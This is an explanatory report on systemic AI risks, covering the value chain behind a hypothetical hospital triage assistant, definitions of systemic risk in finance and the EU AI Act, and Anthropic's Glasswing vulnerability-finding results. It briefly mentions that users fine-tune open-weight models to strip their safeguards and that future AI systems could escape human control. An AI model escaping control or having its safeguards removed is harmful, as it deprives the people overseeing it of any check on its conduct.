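# Systemic AI risks and shared responsibility between developers and deployers

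## Who builds, supplies, deploys and uses AI systems

Systemic AI risks arise from the way many organisations and AI systems depend on or affect one another, so inspecting any one of them would miss the danger. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that a small number of AI models now underpin products in healthcare, finance and education. A fault in one of those models can spread to everything that runs on it. Much of the debate over systemic risks concerns how to divide the work of preventing them between developers, which train the models, and deployers, the organisations that use AI systems in their own activities. The debate is hard to follow without also knowing the several other kinds of company that stand between the two.

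The models discussed here are general-purpose models, which can be used for many tasks and products. The best-known kind is the large language model, which learns from enormous amounts of text and produces text in response to text. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, so most companies that want to sell or use AI rent a model that somebody else trained. The value chain is the series of organisations, from chip makers to deployers, that together put an AI system into use.

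### A triage assistant in 40 hospitals

A hypothetical AI triage assistant helps nurses in the emergency departments of 40 hospitals sort patients by urgency when more arrive than the staff can see at once. A nurse at the front desk types in a patient's complaint, age, pulse and blood pressure. The assistant's software adds standing instructions (which urgency scale to use, which symptoms always count as an emergency) and sends the whole text to a general-purpose model in a distant data centre. The model returns a suggested urgency level with a sentence or two of reasons. The nurse accepts or overrides the suggestion, and the patient goes straight in or waits.

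The company that sells the assistant pays for access to a model trained by another company. The model runs on a cloud service's computers. None of the 40 hospitals has a contract with the model's developer.

If triage assigns a patient too low an urgency level, a life-threatening illness may go unnoticed for hours. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* explains that if the level is too high, scarce staff and beds go to people who could have waited, and the department fills up. Trained nurses already misjudge a substantial minority of cases, which is a large part of the appeal of triage software.

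The 40 hospitals are invented, but real ones are doing similar things. *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the institute, which has eight sites in North Carolina, is putting an AI agent on the telephone line that patients ring for a nurse's advice. In a trial, the share of calls that went straight to a triage nurse fell by almost two-thirds. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a study in which emergency department nurses using an AI tool identified patients in need of critical care more accurately, and patients moved through the department faster. The wider evidence is weaker than these two cases suggest. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour and El-Banna, 2026) reviewed 27 studies and found that AI models rank adult patients by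 risk well, but that few researchers had tested the models outside the setting that produced them. Ashour and El-Banna caution that good ranking does not establish that patients fare better.

### The actors

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) calls an organisation "upstream" of another if it provides something that the other's AI work depends on, and calls the recipient "downstream". The chip suppliers are furthest upstream in the triage case. They include Nvidia, which designs processors, and TSMC, which manufactures them. A cloud supplier, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Microsoft Azure, fills data centres with those chips and rents out the computing power. The developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, trains the general-purpose model and makes it available. The application vendor builds the triage product on that model.

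Each hospital is a deployer. The nurse is the user, who operates the system or reads its output. The patient is an affected person, someone whose life the output affects whether or not they use the system. So is a patient further down the queue who waits longer because someone else moved up. Regulators are outside this chain, and for a product like this one they would typically include a medical device authority and a data protection authority.

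The terms for these roles vary from one text to the next. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses "deployer" for the company that adapts a model to a particular purpose, which in the triage case is the application vendor. EU law uses "deployer" for the hospital and "provider" for the developer. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counts hospitals among the "users" of AI in its guidance for companies, according to OECD Watch's *New OECD due diligence guidance for responsible AI*.

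What each actor in the triage case can change and see depends partly on its contracts, but a typical arrangement looks like this:

| Actor | Can change | Can see | Cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supplier | Design, price and supply of chips | Orders from its customers | What most customers run on the chips |
| Cloud supplier | Computing capacity, prices, customers' access | Volume of traffic and, under some terms, its content | Whether a suggested urgency level was right |
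| Developer | The model's training, safeguards, versions and terms of use | Training data, results of internal tests | Local procedures, patients' outcomes, often the fact that hospitals use the model for triage |
| Application vendor | Standing instructions, screen design, choice of model | Suggestions across all 40 hospitals, if contracts allow | Most of the training data and internal tests; what became of the patients |
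| Hospital (deployer) | Whether and where to use the assistant, staffing, backup procedures | Its own patients' outcomes, how often nurses override | How the developer trained the model; results at the other 39 hospitals |
| Nurse (user) | The decision about the patient at the desk | The patient and the suggestion | How the suggestion came about; the error rate elsewhere |
| Patient (affected person) | Very little, beyond asking for a second look or complaining | The wait and the care | Often, that software played any part |
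| Regulator | Rules, permission to sell, penalties | What companies file and report | Daily use; in many cases, which products share a model |

Only the vendor has a view across all 40 hospitals, but it does not normally learn how the patients fared. Each hospital learns this only for its own patients. Technical and local knowledge are similarly divided. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that developers generally have more expertise and money, while vendors and deployers are better placed to understand the setting where people will use the product.

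Reed and colleagues conclude that no single actor fully understands how the whole system works, and they explain why a risk can stay hidden from the organisation at the end of the chain. A company upstream may know of the risk but keep quiet for commercial reasons, or may not know that it has created one. Risks that arise only when the parts are combined are harder to detect. Suppose the developer releases a version of the model that words its doubtful answers more cautiously, and the vendor's software treats cautious wording as a sign of low urgency. Engineers who tested either part alone would find nothing wrong.

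The term "chain" is a simplification. Cen and colleagues started from 36 developers and related companies, gathered more than 13,000 public documents from November 2022 to October 2026, and extracted from them a network of about 9,700 organisations with links running in many directions. Many organisations hold several roles. OpenAI does research, supplies models to other companies and runs its own chatbot, and some cloud suppliers also train models and sell finished applications. Some links form loops, as when user data goes back to developers to improve the next model. The network is incomplete because public documents omit private deals and coverage is densest around the large developers.

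### What passes between them

Bengio and colleagues set out a scale of model access. At one end, a company keeps its model entirely to itself, and at the other, anyone may download the model along with its training data and code. The triage vendor is in between. It uses the developer's model through an application programming interface (API), a channel by which one company's software sends requests to another's and receives the results, so the developer never hands over the model.

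The developer may, however, give the cloud supplier a copy of its model, which affects who can read what the nurses type. Amazon Bedrock is an AWS service that gives customers access to models from several developers. According to AWS's *Data protection*, AWS copies a developer's software into accounts that the developer cannot enter, so the developer sees neither the activity logs nor the prompts (the text customers send to the model). For most models on the service, AWS staff do not review the text either. Three recent Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, are exceptions. AWS's *Data retention* states that AWS keeps their prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and may have people review them, because Anthropic makes human review a condition of access. AWS does not pass the text on to Anthropic.

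When Fable 5 appeared in June 2026, however, customers on Bedrock initially had to agree to share their prompts with Anthropic, a requirement that the security research firm Securosis complained about at the time. A single product launch can therefore change the "can see" column of a table like the one above.

Model updates and withdrawals also affect vendors downstream. A vendor can usually choose a dated version of a model, which stays fixed, or a general name that the developer points at newer versions. OpenAI updated the model behind one such name, "chat-latest", on 7 October 2026, and advised customers to use other models for finished products. Fixed versions are eventually retired too. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, according to its *Model deprecations*. Once the model is retired, requests to it fail. The company tells customers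 to test replacements well in advance, and warns those on cloud platforms to check which dates apply to them instead of waiting for an email.

Customers sometimes find these schedules hard to read. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's forum, one customer asked whether the undated name for GPT-5 mini would keep working after a dated version shuts down, and which model it would then point to. This matters to the triage vendor because a different model behind the same name could rate the same chest pain differently in 40 emergency departments, and nothing on the nurses' screens would show that the model had changed.

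Documentation is supposed to cover such gaps. Developers publish descriptions of what a model can do, how it performed in tests and where it tends to fail, and the vendor relies on them because it cannot repeat most of that work. But Bengio and colleagues observe that developers withhold much of what they know about training data and internal safety tests, sometimes for sound reasons such as security. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) adds that companies along the chain often disclose little about whom they depend on or who depends on them. As a result, a hospital may not know which model its assistant runs on.

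Access to a model comes with usage terms, which are conditions on what customers may do with it. The developer sets some, the cloud supplier adds its own, and the vendor writes more into its contracts with hospitals. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that customers are responsible for what they and their users put into the service and for what they generate with it. It also allows AWS to scan automatically for breaches of its own terms and the developers' terms. In the triage case, the cloud supplier may therefore be enforcing the developer's rules on a vendor whose prompts the developer cannot read.

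Incident reports go upstream, from users towards developers. The OECD describes an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, such as injury or a failure to respect human rights, and an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. A nurse who notices that the assistant keeps rating chest pain in older women too low has found at least a hazard. For the developer to hear of it, she has to tell the hospital, someone at the hospital has to tell the vendor, and someone at the vendor has to decide that the fault lies in the model and not in the vendor's own instructions.

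Companies seldom make such events public themselves. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to companies' mandatory filings with the US securities regulator and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. These filings are meant for investors, so the figure does not cover what a vendor might tell a hospital in private.

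### Models that anyone can download

In most of the arrangements above, the developer controls access to the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines, alter it and pass it on. Well-known examples are Meta's Llama, DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen.

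*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes a European university hospital that installed a Qwen model on its own premises and connected it to its patient records, so that clinicians could search and summarise files without the data leaving the building. After a month's trial with 28 physicians, the hospital opened it to everyone, and 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations with it over five months. The hospital is both application vendor and deployer, and it needs no cloud supplier to run the model. Alibaba, which developed Qwen, cannot see the prompts or retire the hospital's copy. Only people inside the hospital are left to notice faults, and their voluntary feedback fell once the assistant became routine.

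A developer that releases a model's weights permanently loses control of them. Bengio and colleagues note that websites hosting the model can take it down, but copies already on other people's computers remain, and the developer cannot make anyone install a correction. Companies that build on the model inherit its flaws. Users can also train it a little further to remove its safeguards, the training and filters that make it refuse harmful requests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have already done this to thousands of open-weight text models. It also notes that such models tend to pass through more stages of modification and redistribution, often across borders. Several organisations that have never dealt with one another may have altered a model before it reaches a hospital.

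### Externality, responsibility, liability and accountability

Many potential harms from AI are externalities, as Bengio and colleagues note, because they fall on people who neither made the product nor bought it. An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the one who decides on it. For example, someone who drives to work in rush hour considers the petrol and their own time, but not the delay their car causes other drivers.

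In emergency triage, for example, Ashour and El-Banna project that AI assistance could reduce missed critical illnesses by 12 to 38 per 10,000 visits and add 45 to 120 false alarms. These figures come from a model based on one set of assumptions, rather than from real patients. Each false alarm would take up a bed or a doctor's attention, and the people who waited longer as a result would have had no say in the hospital's decision to buy the system.

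Three terms describe what an actor may owe to others when its choices put them at risk. Responsibility is the duty to act against a risk before harm occurs. Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm afterwards. Accountability means having to answer for one's conduct to someone who can impose consequences. A hospital that published the assistant's error rate every month would therefore not be accountable for it if nobody who read the figure could impose any.

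## What makes a risk systemic

The term "systemic risk" came to AI policy from finance, and its meaning changed along the way. A bank supervisor, a scientist advising governments on AI safety and an official enforcing the EU's AI Act may each mean something different by it. The definition matters because it can determine which dangers a company must look for.

### The meaning in finance

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) traces the idea of systemic risk through research on bank failures. In one of the most cited definitions, Kaufman and Scott describe it as the risk of "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts". When a bank collapses because it lent badly, that is an ordinary business failure. The risk is systemic if the collapse could bring down other banks, or if one shock could bring down many banks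 at once.

The European Systemic Risk Board is the EU body that watches for such threats. In a report for its scientific committee, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, trace them to five sources:

- Liquidity mismatch: banks take deposits that customers can withdraw at any time and lend the money out for years. Most depositors never check on their bank. If bad news makes many of them doubt it at once, the bank cannot turn its loans into cash fast enough, and the panic may spread to other banks.
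- Common exposure: many institutions face the same danger, such as a wave of mortgage defaults, even if they have no dealings with one another.
- Interconnectedness: institutions have claims on one another, so one default can pass down a line of creditors or hit everyone who deals with one large hub.
- Lack of substitutes: a critical service has very few suppliers. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike brought down millions of Windows machines, and someone had to repair each one by hand.
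- Leverage: institutions hold a lot of debt relative to their own funds. Rising prices let them borrow and buy more, which raises prices further. When prices fall, they all have to sell together.

Common exposure, interconnectedness and lack of substitutes carry over easily to the 40 hospitals that share a triage assistant. They run on the same model, they send patients to one another when they are full, and none could switch to a different assistant in a morning. Leverage has no obvious counterpart, but liquidity mismatch has a partial one, because trust can vanish suddenly. Nurses who have relied on the assistant for a year without checking it might all stop using it the day a fatal error makes the news. Cecchetti and colleagues cite research suggesting that people lose trust in algorithms faster than in other people, and forgive algorithms less.

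### How features of AI could feed the five sources

Cecchetti and colleagues then list 11 existing features of AI and ask which of the five sources each could create or make worse.

| Feature of AI | How it could destabilise finance | Sources it feeds |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring challenges | Neither users nor authorities can fully check complex systems, so exposures build up out of sight | All five |
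| Concentration and entry barriers | A few AI suppliers become hubs, and customers struggle to leave one that is in trouble | Liquidity mismatch, common exposure, interconnectedness, lack of substitutes |
| Model uniformity | Institutions that use similar models take similar positions and react alike to news | Four of the five, chiefly common exposure, liquidity mismatch and leverage |
| Overreliance | Users follow the output blindly, neglect other information, then flee when an error comes to light | Liquidity mismatch, common exposure, interconnectedness, lack of substitutes |
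| Speed | Reactions to a shock outrun anyone's ability to stop them | Common exposure, interconnectedness, lack of substitutes, leverage |
| Opacity and concealment | Firms can hide risky positions behind systems that outsiders cannot follow | Liquidity mismatch, common exposure, interconnectedness |
| Malicious uses | A manipulator uses AI to talk many investors into a position, then bets against it | Liquidity mismatch, common exposure, interconnectedness |
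| Hallucinations (plausible but false output) | Many investors act on the same falsehood and sell when they discover it | Liquidity mismatch, common exposure |
| Dependence on past data | Models underestimate rare disasters, so their users take too much risk | Liquidity mismatch, common exposure |
| Untested legal status | A court ruling disables a supplier that customers cannot easily replace | Lack of substitutes |
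| Inscrutability | Surprising behaviour or a newly found flaw sets off a run | Liquidity mismatch |

They add two features that AI may acquire in future. Systems could escape human control, and people could come to rely on AI so completely that they can no longer do the work themselves. Each feature would contribute to every source of systemic risk except leverage.

The table lists mechanisms but not their likelihood or severity. Cecchetti and colleagues warn that a feature with two entries may be more dangerous than one with four, and they call their list speculative. Much of their support comes from older episodes. They illustrate concealment with AIG, the insurer whose hidden exposures came to light in 2008. For speed, they use the "flash crash", a sudden plunge in prices set off by automated trading, though they concede that prices have so far recovered quickly. Uniformity also predates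 AI. Four suppliers already held more than half the market for financial risk management software, and risk managers had all learned from the same textbooks. In a shorter policy note, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues narrow the 11 features to five that could amplify risks: concentration, uniformity, monitoring challenges, overreliance and speed. None of these requires an especially powerful model, and a mediocre one would be enough if every bank used it.

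### Two wider meanings

The *International AI Safety Report* uses the term more broadly, for risks that result from the widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI across society and the economy. These risks can arise without anything breaking down. Bengio and colleagues examine two of them, the effects on jobs and on human autonomy, meaning people's ability to make informed choices and act on them. If each of 10,000 employers hires one fewer trainee because AI does the routine work, no single employer's decision is alarming, but together they leave 10,000 young people looking for a first job. The report classifies weapons and cyberattacks separately, as malicious use, and unreliable or uncontrolled systems as malfunctions.

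The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, takes a third approach. Under the legal definition on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a systemic risk must meet three conditions. It must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale across the value chain. The law presumes that any general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

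A code of practice from July 2025, which developers can sign to show that they comply, names four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation. (The duties that follow are a matter for the later section on law.)

Hacker and colleagues consider three readings of the word "specific". If the kind of harm had to be unique to the most advanced models, almost nothing would qualify, since older models can also help with disinformation or cyberattacks. If the most advanced models only had to share the ability that causes the harm, such as producing text, almost everything would qualify. Hacker and colleagues would like a more open rule, but conclude that the law supports a middle reading, which requires the most advanced models to make the danger significantly greater than older models do.

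That reading has odd results. Models hallucinate less as they improve, so false answers that mislead millions of people might not count as a systemic risk. A model can also drop out of the definition when better ones appear, even though people keep using it exactly as before.

In finance, a risk is systemic because of the links and shared dependencies between institutions. For Bengio and colleagues, whether a risk is systemic depends on how widely people use AI, and under the Act it depends on how capable the model is.

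### Thirteen categories from 86 documents

Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) reviewed the academic literature on systemic risks from AI in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. They acknowledged that the EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk differs from the usage in finance, but adopted it because they considered the Act likely to set a precedent elsewhere. Their search of three academic databases returned 1,781 documents, or 1,452 without duplicates. Three researchers independently screened the titles and abstracts, checked 112 documents in full and kept 86.

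From these they drew 13 categories of risk: control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security and warfare. They also listed 50 contributing sources, some of which would be familiar to a bank supervisor, such as algorithmic monoculture, dependency on providers and "centralized platforms deployed at scale". Others, such as terrorists' access to AI or the use of AI to make pathogens deadlier, have little to do with shared dependence.

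The range of risks is wide partly because the search terms included "existential risk", "catastrophic harm" and "societal impact", which were bound to bring in almost any large harm. Uuk and colleagues describe the list as a first version from a rapid reading, note that many of the documents had not been peer reviewed, and take no position on whether any of the risks is plausible. The list is useful for seeing what scholars worry about. Uuk and colleagues also observe that these risks tend to build up gradually, more like climate change than a sudden event, which makes them very different from a bank run.

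### Accident, misuse and structure

An older classification sorts AI risks by where someone could intervene. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, observed that most analysts divided the risks into misuse and accidents. In misuse, a person uses AI unethically, and the remedy is to deter them or deny them access. In an accident, a system behaves in a way nobody intended, and the remedy is more careful engineering. Both remedies assume that one person or company could greatly reduce the danger by acting differently.

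Zwetsloot and Dafoe added the category of structural risk, for situations in which the risk would stay much the same even if one actor changed its behaviour. Their historical example is the European railways before the First World War. The railways worked as their engineers intended, but their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. According to one prominent but still contested account, this helped cause a war that few had planned.

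Structural pressures can also contribute to what looks like an accident. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the emergency brake off. The engineers feared that a car that braked too readily would look bad beside competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

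The categories therefore overlap, as *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out. They also differ in what they imply about blame. Rohin Shah, replying to the LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, remarked that people blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents, whereas "structural" suggests that no one person or organisation was at fault. A company under criticism therefore has a reason to call a risk structural.

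### Four hard cases

The definitions give different results for some cases. The finance column below extends the European Systemic Risk Board's definition by analogy, because the Board's remit is the financial system.

| Case | Finance, by analogy | Bengio and colleagues | AI Act | Zwetsloot and Dafoe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model helps one attacker make a weapon | No | No, malicious use | Yes, if the most advanced models add significantly to the danger | Misuse |
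| One firm uses a biased hiring tool | No | No | No, though the tool may be "high-risk" | Accident |
| Every firm uses the same biased hiring tool | Yes, common exposure | Yes by the wording, if it runs on a highly capable general-purpose model | Disputed | Accident or structure, depending on whose behaviour changes |
| One update changes a chatbot for hundreds of millions of people | Yes, if many depend on it and cannot easily switch | Yes, if serious harm follows | Depends on what the update changes | Accident |

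Definitions of systemic risk differ most sharply over biological weapons. A pathogen released by one attacker could do more damage than any bank run, but it would spread through contact between people, and the attacker would need only one model, whether or not anyone else used it. A finance scholar would therefore call the attack an external shock. Under the AI Act, it is close to the standard example of systemic risk. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) observes that the code of practice puts weapons of this kind at the core of systemic risk. The same paper examines ESM3, a model that designs proteins, and finds that it meets many of the Act's criteria for systemic risk, but it is unclear whether ESM3 can do a wide enough range of tasks to count as general-purpose. A dangerous biological model could thus fall outside the Act's definition because it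 is too specialized.

A single biased hiring tool is not a systemic risk under any definition. An applicant it rejects unfairly is wronged but can still apply to other firms. The AI Act instead classes such tools as "high-risk", because employment is one of the uses it lists. According to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), the high-risk class depends mainly on what a system is for, while systemic risk depends on what the underlying model can do.

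When every firm buys the same hiring tool, applicants can't avoid its bias by applying elsewhere. Hacker and colleagues argue that discrimination on this scale is systemic under the Act too. They acknowledge that research on whether larger models are more biased is mixed, and base part of their argument on the wider use of the most advanced models. That argument is weaker if the hiring tool runs on a small or older model, as it easily could. The code of practice calls for developers to consider discrimination but doesn't include it among its four named risks. The 2026 edition of the safety report doesn't examine bias, so its answer in the table is based only on the definition. As for structure, a vendor that fixes the tool helps applicants far more than a single employer that stops using it.

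From the users' side, the chatbot update resembles CrowdStrike's, since in both cases a change they did not choose reached all of them at once. If the new chatbot version manipulates its users, the Act's code explicitly lists that risk. But if it only gives slightly worse medical advice, an older model might be just as bad, and the risk would be hard to call specific to the most advanced models.

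### Is any large harm now systemic?

Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, calls systemic risk a catch-all term and argues that the AI Act uses it as a stand-in for not knowing what general-purpose models will do. Most of the systemic risks attributed to AI are speculative and diffuse, unlike the 2008 financial crisis, which economists could study. Carey notes that the term was applied broadly before AI, with the OECD using it as early as 2003 for threats to health, transport, the environment and telecommunications. Carey does not oppose regulating the models, but objects that a vague legal category leaves developers to decide much of what it covers.

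Hacker and colleagues object that the same definition is too narrow. Both criticisms can be right, because the Act strictly limits which models can pose a systemic risk but defines the qualifying harms loosely.

A loose definition of "systemic" makes it harder to work out who should do what, because it covers risks that need different remedies. One developer can make its own model refuse to help with a weapon. Better refusals would not help if all employers rejected the same applicants because they used the same tool, and someone would have to ask why they all bought it. A loose definition may still suit a law, since legislators cannot list every danger in advance.

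Other accounts make interaction essential. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) holds that systemic risks emerge from interactions between AI systems and society rather than from the failure of individual systems, so they can arise even when every system works as designed. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) starts from emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour of the whole that nobody could deduce from the parts. Read strictly, these accounts would exclude the chatbot update, which is one fault in one product. But as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) points out, shared models can produce simultaneous failures without one failure causing another. Finance has counted this kind of common exposure as systemic for decades.

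In this report, a risk is systemic when the danger lies in the dependence between actors and systems, not in any one of them. A rough check is to ask whether one actor's use of AI would do about the same harm if nobody else were using AI in a similar way. If it would, the risk is not systemic, however severe. By this check, a lone attacker's weapon is not a systemic risk, and a hiring tool is one only if many firms use it. A chatbot update is also a systemic risk if the harm grows because so many people rely on the same model. For example, a hospital can cope with one patient who followed bad advice, but perhaps not with thousands on the same night.

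The definition covers sudden common shocks, failures that spread from one organisation to the next, and harms that build up slowly, such as the missing trainee jobs. It does not require a frontier model or irreversible harm. Hacker and colleagues include irreversibility among their four criteria, alongside scale, collective harm and complexity, but the definition here also covers failures like CrowdStrike's faulty update, where engineers eventually repaired the affected machines. Two hospitals using the same assistant would hardly count as a system and 40 may well, but there is no exact threshold.

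Nor does calling a risk systemic settle who could prevent it. Better testing by a single developer might have stopped the chatbot update.

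## The argument that no single actor can remove a systemic risk

Writers on systemic risk often argue that no single actor can remove one, so that many actors must share the work of prevention. The economists Heal and Kunreuther (2010), in *In a networked world, no longer controlling our own destinies*, wrote that the risks to your part of a connected system "aren't preventable by you alone". Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

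1. The harm depends on what many actors do together.
2. No one actor sees the whole pattern.
3. No one actor controls enough of the pattern to stop the harm.
4. Whoever pays for prevention gets only part of the benefit.

The premise about control is enough by itself, because if no single actor controls enough to stop the harm, none can remove the risk alone, however well they see it and whatever they stand to gain. The premise about payment helps explain why actors who could reduce the risk often don't. Each premise holds for only some risks.

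### Harm that takes many actors

The first premise follows almost automatically from the definition in the previous section, which places the danger in the dependence between actors. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, uses Hurricane Katrina as an example. The recovery effort concentrated on the broken levee and produced a $14.5 billion flood control system, but run-down public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths. According to the essay, AI governance repeats this mistake because each company reduces the hazards in its own component and nobody checks whether overall harm falls.

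Sometimes a system causes harm even though none of its components is faulty. Terren (2025), in *Beyond Safe Models*, gives the example of social media recommender systems, which choose what each user sees next. They work as their engineers intended but still amplify misinformation, because the platforms profit from attention.

A systemic risk can have many causes without requiring many actors to change their behaviour. In the Katrina example, one could argue that most of those people would have survived if the levee had held, whatever the state of public services. Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, describe a similar case, the bombing of Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988. Someone checked in the bag containing the bomb in Malta, and it travelled through Frankfurt to London, where it was loaded onto the Pan Am plane. Nobody inspected it at Frankfurt or Heathrow.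 The attack could succeed only if several organisations missed the bomb, so any one of them could have prevented it.

The missing trainee jobs from the previous section are different, because if one of the 10,000 employers decided to hire a trainee after all, 9,999 young people would still be looking for work. The first premise supports the argument only for harms like this one, where each contribution is small and the harm would happen without it.

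### What each actor can see

In the triage case, the vendor, the hospitals and the developer each see a different part of what happens. Cecchetti and colleagues describe the same problem in banking. A bank may be exposed to the clients of its clients' clients, and such links are "probably not fully observed". Supervisors' stress tests rely partly on tables of what banks owe one another. These tables do not show a shared AI model, because two banks can use the same model without owing each other anything. It is also possible that no one notices a service has no substitute until it fails. In 2008, even firms that had contracts with the insurer AIG could not see most of its other exposures, and they rushed to close their positions when it got into trouble.

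Companies can also miss evidence of risk in their own files. The Knight essay cites the legal scholar Kenneth Bamberger, who found that the routines that make a firm efficient can filter out the risk information regulators most want. For example, a triage vendor that sorts complaints by customer might handle one fault at 12 hospitals as 12 unrelated support requests.

But these blind spots depend on reporting requirements, which can change. Cen and colleagues mapped much of the AI supply chain from public documents alone, and an authority that could demand to see contracts would map much more of it. Organizations can also guard against a failure without knowing its cause. A hospital that keeps paper triage forms and trains its nurses to use them can cope with losing its AI assistant, whether because of a bad update, a cyberattack or a supplier's bankruptcy. Poor visibility is a good explanation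 for why systemic risks go unaddressed for so long, but it is only weak evidence that nobody could address them.

### What each actor can change

The obvious objection to the premise about control is that a developer can repair a defect for everyone at once. Suppose the triage assistant underrates chest pain in older women because of a flaw in the underlying model. If the developer corrects the model, patients at all 40 hospitals benefit, even where staff never noticed the problem. The premise is close to false for defects in models that customers reach over the internet. The main exceptions are vendors that stay on an older version of the model and organisations that run their own copies of an open-weight model. The same update channel also lets one company cause failures for many customers at once, as CrowdStrike did.

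A developer can do much less when the flaw is in somebody else's software. Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026 to find security flaws using its strongest models, is a good test of this. Partner companies use the models on their own products, while Anthropic scans open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse and which other companies build into their products. Anthropic has money, expertise and good reason to want the flaws fixed, but only the maintainers who look after each project can release an official fix, and many of them are volunteers. The flaws are in ordinary software, not AI models, but they raise the same question of who can fix them.

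Anthropic publishes a ledger of the security flaws it finds. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck reviewed the 2 November 2026 version, and Poireault (2026) reported his results in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Excluding duplicates and withdrawn entries, the ledger listed 5,276 flaws and marked 217 as fixed. Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers and had yet to report the remaining 193.

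The dashboard kept by Anthropic (2026) shows that, by the same date, maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 flaws reported across 680 projects. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never answered the report, whereas the 217 are only the entries with the status "fixed". By the higher count, about one in eight reported flaws had a fix.

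Whether patching is improving also depends on which figures are compared. In May, maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or about one in 16, according to figures reproduced on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026). The share had therefore doubled by November. But VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 15 more entries marked as fixed between September and November, while Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings to its total.

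Part of the delay is on Anthropic's side, so these numbers don't prove that the finder of a flaw is powerless without the maintainers. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) acknowledged that staff had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws. Some reports were also wrong. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, concluded that 19 of 34 reports from the project described no vulnerability. He rated six as minor, and the other nine were still awaiting assessment. Cornelißen adds that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain its harsh tone, although he found its individual figures correct.

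The ledger also omits the repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make in their own products, and it doesn't show how many users install a patch after its release. According to Anthropic's dashboard, a released patch may not be widely installed. A maintainer can fix a program in an afternoon but has no way to make a hospital, for example, update its copy.

Companies that own the code seem to move faster. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), Anthropic says it has made over 18,000 repairs to its own systems. In an earlier update on Glasswing, it reported that a release from one partner, the security company Palo Alto Networks, had contained more than five times the usual number of patches. An internal "issue" may be much smaller than a flaw worth reporting to an outside project, so the figures of 18,000 and 629 are not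 directly comparable. These companies also have paid engineers, which many open-source projects lack. Still, the contrast suggests that finding flaws is no longer the hard part, and that repairs depend on who can change the code and has the staff to do it.

The finder of a flaw does control when to publish it. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) normally gives maintainers 30 days instead of 90 before the company publishes a serious flaw, starting in January 2027. The company reasons that if one model can find a flaw, others increasingly will too, so secrecy protects users for less time than it used to. It concedes that shorter deadlines may put more pressure on maintainers, and promises to include a patch or workaround with its reports where possible. If no fix is ready after 30 days, publication alerts both users and attackers to the flaw.

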